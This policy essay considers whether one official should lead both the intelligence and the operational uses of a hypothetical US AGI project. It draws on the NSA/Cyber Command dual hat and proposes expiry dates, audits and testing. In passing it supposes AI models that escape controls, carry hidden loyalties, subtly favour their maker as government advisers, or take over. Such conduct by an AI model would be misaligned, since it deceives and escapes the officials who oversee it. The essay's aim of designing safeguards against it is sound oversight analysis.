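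Research on coups gives some support for keeping rival security forces. Political scientist Erica De Bruin finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who maintain security forces outside the military's command, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*. But The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports her finding that creating a new intelligence service or popular militia raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. She found no significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police.

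Her cases include Ghana, Mali, Sierra Leone and Cuba, and the parallel is loose because an AI laboratory is not a militia. If it holds at all, it favours keeping several centres of AI expertise from the start, because the leader of a dominant project might treat a new competitor as a threat.

A bigger difference is that private companies build the most advanced AI, whereas the Secretary of Defense can give orders to both the NSA and Cyber Command. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. The official in charge of an AGI project might have less real power than the joint leader of the NSA and Cyber Command, because the people who understood the models would work for the companies.

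A company might also gain power through the officials who supervise it. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the government puts all American AI development under a nine-member council. A company called Apex AI gets only three seats but supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The advisers subtly favour Apex, and its executives eventually get their way without seizing power. Giving officials more control over companies would make this harder, but it could also help an official seize power.

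Separate leaders would be a weaker check if both relied on one company's model. Suppose different people led the NSA and Cyber Command, and each asked the same model whether an operation was lawful. A hidden fault or loyalty in the model could mislead them both.

AI may also change too fast for a certification rule like the one that protects the dual hat. A command whose staff and equipment change gradually can tolerate a process that takes years. But if a review of an AI model took 18 months and the project produced a new model every six months, there would be three newer models by the time the first one passed.

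The legal default would also matter more. Under a rule like section 1642, the head of an AGI project could become much more powerful with each new model while officials were still arguing about the conditions for splitting the role.

How serious this problem is depends on how fast AI improves, which nobody can predict with confidence. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but when asked about all occupations, they gave the same chance by 2116. The questions are so similar that the 69-year gap is a reason to distrust both answers.

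### The case for a single leader

Some arguments for unified leadership are stronger for AGI than for cyber operations. One is that a single leader would be responsible for both development and operations, whereas separate leaders could blame each other. For example, if a model escaped its controls and shut down a hospital's network, the head of development could blame reckless use and the head of operations could blame poor safeguards.

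A single leader may also secure the project better. Each organisation with its own copy of a model gives foreign spies another data centre, group of staff and set of software to attack. A leader with authority over all these organisations could impose one security standard and cut off a suspected spy's access everywhere on the same day.

Separate agencies might also race each other. If an intelligence chief and a military chief were each building a model, both might shorten safety tests for fear that the other would finish first and win the budget. 80,000 Hours accepts that a sole developer would have less reason to neglect safety, and that catastrophic misuse, such as with biological weapons, would be much less likely if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities.

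One LessWrong reader took this reasoning much further, assuming that a human seizure of power would destroy a tenth of the future's value and that an AI takeover would destroy all of it. On those assumptions, a human coup that prevented an AI takeover, for example by ending the race to build AI, would be the lesser evil whenever the probability of a takeover without the coup was above 10%. The expected loss from a takeover would then be more than the tenth lost to the coup.

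Another participant replied that the risks are connected. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it a great deal and would have few people willing to help supervise it. If the AI handed over the power as instructed, it was probably already following its makers' intentions, so *p* was low. This reply seems right, and it applies to milder cases too. A leader who replaces most of his staff with AI has fewer people left to notice when it misbehaves.

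Most of the practical benefits, though, come from having one project, not from putting one person in charge of both its uses. Two independent chiefs could share one secure site and one set of models, much as Obama wanted for Fort Meade. Merging projects might not end racing, because teams inside one project can still compete, as *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out. Rival projects also have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems.

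The argument from responsibility does depend on having one leader. But it works only if outsiders can find out what that leader decided, which has been hard at the NSA and Cyber Command.

### What one national case can support

The dual hat is only one arrangement in one country, but it is enough to show what can happen. After this case, no one can confidently promise that a government will undo a temporary merger once the junior organisation has matured. The case also shows that an official with a lawful chain of command above him can make important choices that his superiors do not see.

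A single case can't show how often leaders abuse combined powers like these. Six people have led both the NSA and Cyber Command, including Hartman as acting head, and there is no public case of any of them abusing the combination. But even if each had a one-in-four chance of doing so, there would be about an 18% chance that none of them did. The record is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, even before considering that secrecy could have hidden abuse.

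Inferences about budgets, appointments and legal defaults transfer best to an AGI project, because its senior officials would still be people with careers, rivals and superiors. They transfer less well to countries whose soldiers and courts are more used to obeying one man. The least trustworthy inference is that an AGI project could safely copy the joint leadership because sixteen years of it at Fort Meade did no obvious harm. Every joint leader so far has needed thousands of people to carry out his orders, and the head of an AGI project might need far fewer.

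## What rules could govern combined leadership of an AGI project?

A law creating an AGI project could settle whether one person may direct both its intelligence work and its operations against adversaries, and for how long. Congress could choose among at least five rules:

- a ban on one person holding both posts;
- a merger that lasts until officials certify that the posts can be split;
- a merger that expires unless officials certify that it is still needed;
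- one leader who must report internal disputes to an outside arbiter;
- two leaders under a common superior.

### A ban on holding both posts

Congress has already banned one combination of intelligence posts. From 1947 to 2004, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) ran the CIA and was also supposed to coordinate the other intelligence agencies. *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (Zelikow 2012) traces the idea of separating the two jobs to President Eisenhower's intelligence advisers. They wanted the DCI to hand most of the CIA's management to deputies, and they wanted a complete separation to be seriously considered if that failed after "a reasonable trial period". The Kennedy administration did not act on this, and later reviews revived the idea several times without success.

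The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave enough support to the proposal to separate the job of Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) from that of running the CIA. The 9/11 Commission found that the DCI had three jobs, which were running the CIA, managing the intelligence community and briefing the President, and that no recent DCI had done all three well. It also argued that the official who divides money among the agencies should not be "both one of the advocates and the judge". According to *The Organizational Arrangements for the Intelligence Community*, part of a 1996 commission's report, other agencies had at times seen the DCI as "less than an honest broker". The head of an AGI project who also commanded its military operations would raise the same suspicion whenever he divided computing time between attack planners and intelligence analysts.

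In December 2004 Congress replaced the Director of Central Intelligence with a Director of National Intelligence (DNI). The U.S. Code section *Director of National Intelligence* bars the DNI from also heading the CIA or "any other element of the intelligence community". A companion section bars the DNI's general counsel from also serving as general counsel elsewhere in government. An AGI law could usefully copy the rule on general counsels too, since two leaders who share a lawyer might both get the same bad advice.

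If a ban on combined leadership fails, it will probably be because one of the separate leaders has no power. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged that an intelligence director who didn't run a major agency might have a weaker base of support. Zelikow reports that President Bush's advisory board warned in 2002 that a dual-hatted CIA head would be better than a "bureaucratically impotent official". Congress could avoid this weakness in an AGI project by giving each leader a separate budget, staff and share of the chips.

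The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* criticised the 2004 reform on other grounds, calling the DNI's job "a lemon" and questioning the assumption that further centralising the intelligence agencies was good. The objection to centralisation has less force against a ban on combined leadership of an AGI project, because a ban divides power and does not require a new central office.

### Does the ban cover a White House task force?

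The 2004 ban does not appear to stop Jay Clayton, the current DNI, from leading the Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the force as an interagency body that coordinates federal policy. The force is not an intelligence agency, and neither is the office of the national cyber director, which Clayton runs as acting director.

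Another line of the same section is harder to square with Clayton's second job, because it provides that the DNI "shall not be located within the Executive Office of the President", and the national cyber director's office is part of it. But the ban on second jobs applies to "the individual serving in the position", while the line about location refers only to the Director. The natural reading is that Congress was deciding where to put the DNI's office, so Clayton's second job is probably lawful.

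His critics have a better argument when they appeal to the line's purpose. The 9/11 Commission wanted the intelligence director inside the Executive Office, although its report recalled the trouble caused in the 1980s when White House staff ran operations while shielded from normal oversight. Brent Scowcroft, who had helped investigate that episode, the Iran-Contra affair, was uneasy about a White House location, according to Zelikow. Congress placed the DNI outside the Executive Office. A DNI who leads two White House bodies comes close to the arrangement Congress rejected.

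Whether the ban would cover an AGI project depends on where the government put it. The DNI could not head a project that was an intelligence agency, but could apparently lead one run from the White House. The ban restricts only the DNI, so it has never prevented one officer from leading both the NSA and Cyber Command.

A ban for an AGI project should therefore apply to powers instead of titles. Nobody who can direct the project's models to collect intelligence should also be able to direct them to attack, whether as permanent head, acting head or chair of a task force. Even this would not cover informal influence, which a person can have over an agency without holding a post there. In November, for example, the Justice Department set up its own AI unit, which Attorney General Todd Blanche said would help the department work with Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something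 called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

### Conditions or an expiry date

The dual hat is the precedent for a rule that ends joint leadership only on certification. The weakness of this rule is that the posts stay joined if no one acts. The same thing happened with the Director of Central Intelligence's two jobs, even without a statute. Eisenhower's advisers suggested a trial period but no date for ending it, and the jobs stayed together for another four decades.

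Conditions for ending combined leadership can protect a new project from splitting too early. If only a few dozen people knew how to run the models, a split in the first months could leave one side with nobody competent to run them. But an expiry date two or three years away would give the same protection and would also prevent combined leadership from continuing through neglect.

Expiry dates are common in American law. Section 702, the surveillance authority that troubled Senator Wyden, lapses unless Congress renews it, so its defenders periodically have to justify it. Expiry dates usually fail because renewal becomes routine. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the President, who benefits from the emergency powers, continues it with a short notice. This makes renewal too easy, and presidents have continued the emergency declared over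 Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. An AGI law could allow officials one or two renewals and then require a new act of Congress.

### An arbiter or a second leader

Congress could instead accept a single leader but require disputes between the intelligence and operations staffs to go to someone outside the project. The interagency review of Glowing Symphony, the 2016 attack on Islamic State's propaganda, worked partly like this.

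The 9/11 Commission proposed something similar for a National Counterterrorism Center, which would combine intelligence with the planning of operations. The commission had no objection to joining the two, but it feared that a central authority might "concentrate too much power in one place", and it left other agencies to carry out the plans. An agency head who objected could take the dispute to the National Security Council and the President.

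An arbiter can settle only the disputes that reach him, and a leader could discourage his staff from objecting or use AI systems that never object. Conflicts would therefore have to be reported automatically. If the operations staff asked a model to wipe a foreign army's server while analysts were using another model to read its messages, the software would notify the arbiter before anyone complained. The arbiter would also need time and technical staff. The National Security Council's staff might lack both, since the 9/11 Commission found that daily coordination consumed its time even after it had grown by half.

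The armed forces are a precedent for having two leaders under a common superior. Since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the Army, Navy and other services have trained and equipped forces, combatant commanders have commanded them in operations, and both have answered to the Secretary of Defense. In an AGI project, a chief of intelligence and a chief of operations could likewise answer to one Secretary and use models that a third official built.

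The common superior could become the joint leader in all but name by deciding every dispute himself. But he would have many other duties, and whenever he overruled one of the chiefs, Congress could question that chief about it. A common superior also fits well with a ban on combined leadership, since the ban separates the leaders and the superior settles their disagreements. That combination is probably the best of the five options if the government can find two capable leaders at the start. Otherwise, an expiring merger is the next best choice.

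### Dividing access as well as titles

Published work on AI and concentrated power has focused on who can use the systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces buy their AI from several suppliers. It also recommends that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, and that governments avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

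An official with one post and unrestricted access to the best model could be more dangerous than an official with two posts and narrow access. Whatever rule Congress chose about combining the posts, the software should require approval from two people in different chains of command for the most dangerous uses, much as American nuclear forces do not let one person handle a weapon alone.

### A certification rule with the default reversed

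Suppose Congress created an AGI project in 2028 and decided that it needed a joint head at first. The dual hat's certification rule, rewritten so that inaction ends the merger, might look like this:

- One person may direct both the intelligence and the operational uses of the project's models until 1 March 2031. On that day, two deputies whom the Senate has already confirmed take over one use each.
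- The joint head may stay for another 12 months if the Secretary of Defense and the DNI both certify that separate heads would cause serious harm, even if they shared models under a written agreement.
- The two officials may certify this twice. After that, only a new act of Congress can extend the merger.
- The President or the Secretary may separate the posts earlier for any reason.

The DNI replaces the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs as the second certifier because section 1642 gave the intelligence side no vote. Unlike section 1642, the last item allows a split if the joint head abuses the position.

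The certifiers would need evidence of four things, the first being that the project needs a joint head. For one month each year, the deputies would run the two uses without the joint head, and an outside auditor would record how many disputes they had and how long they took to settle them. If they settled nearly everything within hours, the certifiers would have little basis for claiming that splitting the leadership would cause serious harm. The exercise would also keep the project ready for a split. Otherwise, officials could truthfully say every year that a split would be too disruptive.

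The second is safety. Testers outside the project would examine every new model, including for hidden loyalty to one person, before anyone used it for intelligence or operations. A failed test is a reason not to use the model, but it doesn't affect how many leaders the project should have. If the joint head used a model that the testers had rejected or never seen, however, the certificate would lapse at once. Otherwise the certificate would stay yearly, however often new models were tested.

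The third rule is to keep a complete record of use. The project would log each order given to a model, with the name of the person who gave it, and send an auditor a copy that the joint head could not alter. To find missing entries, the auditor would have to check the data centre's own records of computing jobs against the log. If one job in 100 was missing from the log, a random sample of 200 jobs from those records would include at least one missing job about 87% of the time.

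The fourth is the protection of people in the United States. An inspector general would count how often the models analysed information about them, how often a court had approved the analysis, and how often it broke the rules. The joint leadership should have to be split if its head conceals a breach, but not over a single honest mistake.

The testers, the auditor and the inspector general would send their full findings to the certifiers and, on the same day, to the House and Senate armed services and intelligence committees, so the certifiers could not edit the findings before members of both parties saw them. The public would get a shorter version with the number of models tested, the number of breaches and the certifiers' reasons.

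### A president who controls both certifiers

The draft would do little to stop a president who wants to keep a loyal joint head, because he chooses the Secretary and the DNI and can dismiss either of them. Adding a third official would not help much, since he could dismiss that one too.

A board might do better, so Congress could require a third certification from the five-member board that oversees the testers. The law could limit each party to three members, require four votes to certify, and bar acting members from voting. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorums and supermajority votes among the tools that Congress may still have for limiting a president's control of an agency.

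The reversed default makes these tools much stronger. Under a rule like section 1642, an empty seat helps keep the posts joined. Under the draft, if a president fired the board's two opposition members, the board would be one vote short and the posts would separate. He could nominate compliant replacements, but the Senate would have to confirm them. If his party controlled the Senate, he might succeed, but the limit of two renewals would then give him at most two extra years.

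None of this would stop a president who ignored the date. Congress could forbid spending on any operation that a joint head ordered after that date, and officials who knowingly spend money without authority can face criminal penalties. But the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute them, also answers to the President.

### An emergency on the expiry date

Suppose a foreign state stole the project's newest model in the last week of February 2031. The President would argue, perhaps rightly, that this was the worst possible time to change leaders.

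The 9/11 Commission rejected a similar argument against reorganising in wartime, pointing out that the United States had created the Joint Chiefs of Staff and built the Pentagon during a war. These examples are only partly reassuring, because both brought people together, and dividing a command in a crisis could well be harder.

The law could let the President delay the split once, for 90 days, by sending Congress written reasons. Any further delay would require a new act, because the President might otherwise keep declaring emergencies to prolong it. If Congress were deadlocked on the ninetieth day, the deputies would take over in the middle of the crisis. They would at least have practised, and the President could still give both of them the same order. The President would mainly lose having one person to settle their disagreements, but the Secretary could do that instead.

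### The objection from executive power

Obama called the conditions in section 1642 an unnecessary burden on the executive, and a later president would probably object more strongly to the draft. The Constitution makes the President commander in chief, so a president could argue that Congress may not decide which officer directs a weapon in wartime.

Congress has a good defence of most of the rule. It creates the offices of the executive branch, and the Congressional Research Service writes that Congress can still reorganise agencies or break them apart. Congress has already made a similar rule by banning the DNI from holding a second job. The draft lets the President choose and dismiss both leaders, and limits only how many posts one person may hold. The board's vote is more vulnerable, because it lets people the President did not choose affect how he organises military operations. If a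 court struck down the vote, the expiry date could survive, provided Congress had written the law so that each part could stand without the others.

Congress would be wise to settle the question of combined leadership before it funds an AGI project, while the President still needs its votes. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto a law reducing his power over agencies. If the project began under combined leadership with no end date, Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto and end it, assuming everyone voted. If the founding law included an expiry date, Congress could end the arrangement by not renewing it.

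### Protection from removal

Trump fired Timothy Haugh without giving a reason. A rule could protect the head of an AGI project from such a dismissal. The traditional method was to let a president remove certain officials only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

The Supreme Court has made it very difficult to protect the head of an AGI project from being fired by the President. On 29 June 2026, it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that such protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission was unconstitutional. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". An AGI project would have no such tradition, and spying and fighting are plainly executive work, so a court would almost certainly let the President fire its head.

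It is probably better for the President to be able to dismiss the project's leader without proving misconduct. Voters control an AGI project mainly through the President and Congress, and a leader whom the President could not dismiss would be harder for them to control. Proving misconduct could take months, during which the leader would still command the models and hold much of the evidence. If *AI-Enabled Coups* is right that AI systems could replace the people who might refuse a leader's orders, a leader protected from dismissal would be especially dangerous.

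The case is stronger for protecting the testers and auditors, who command nothing, from being fired. A president could fire them to hide a fault in a model or an illegal use of it. The Court left open whether Congress may still protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, though in earlier cases it has allowed this for some with limited duties. If Congress placed the testers under a department head and gave them no power to make policy, their protection might survive. It would slightly weaken democratic control, since a protected tester could block a model that an elected president wanted to use. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the President overrule a test result in writing, with a copy to the committees.
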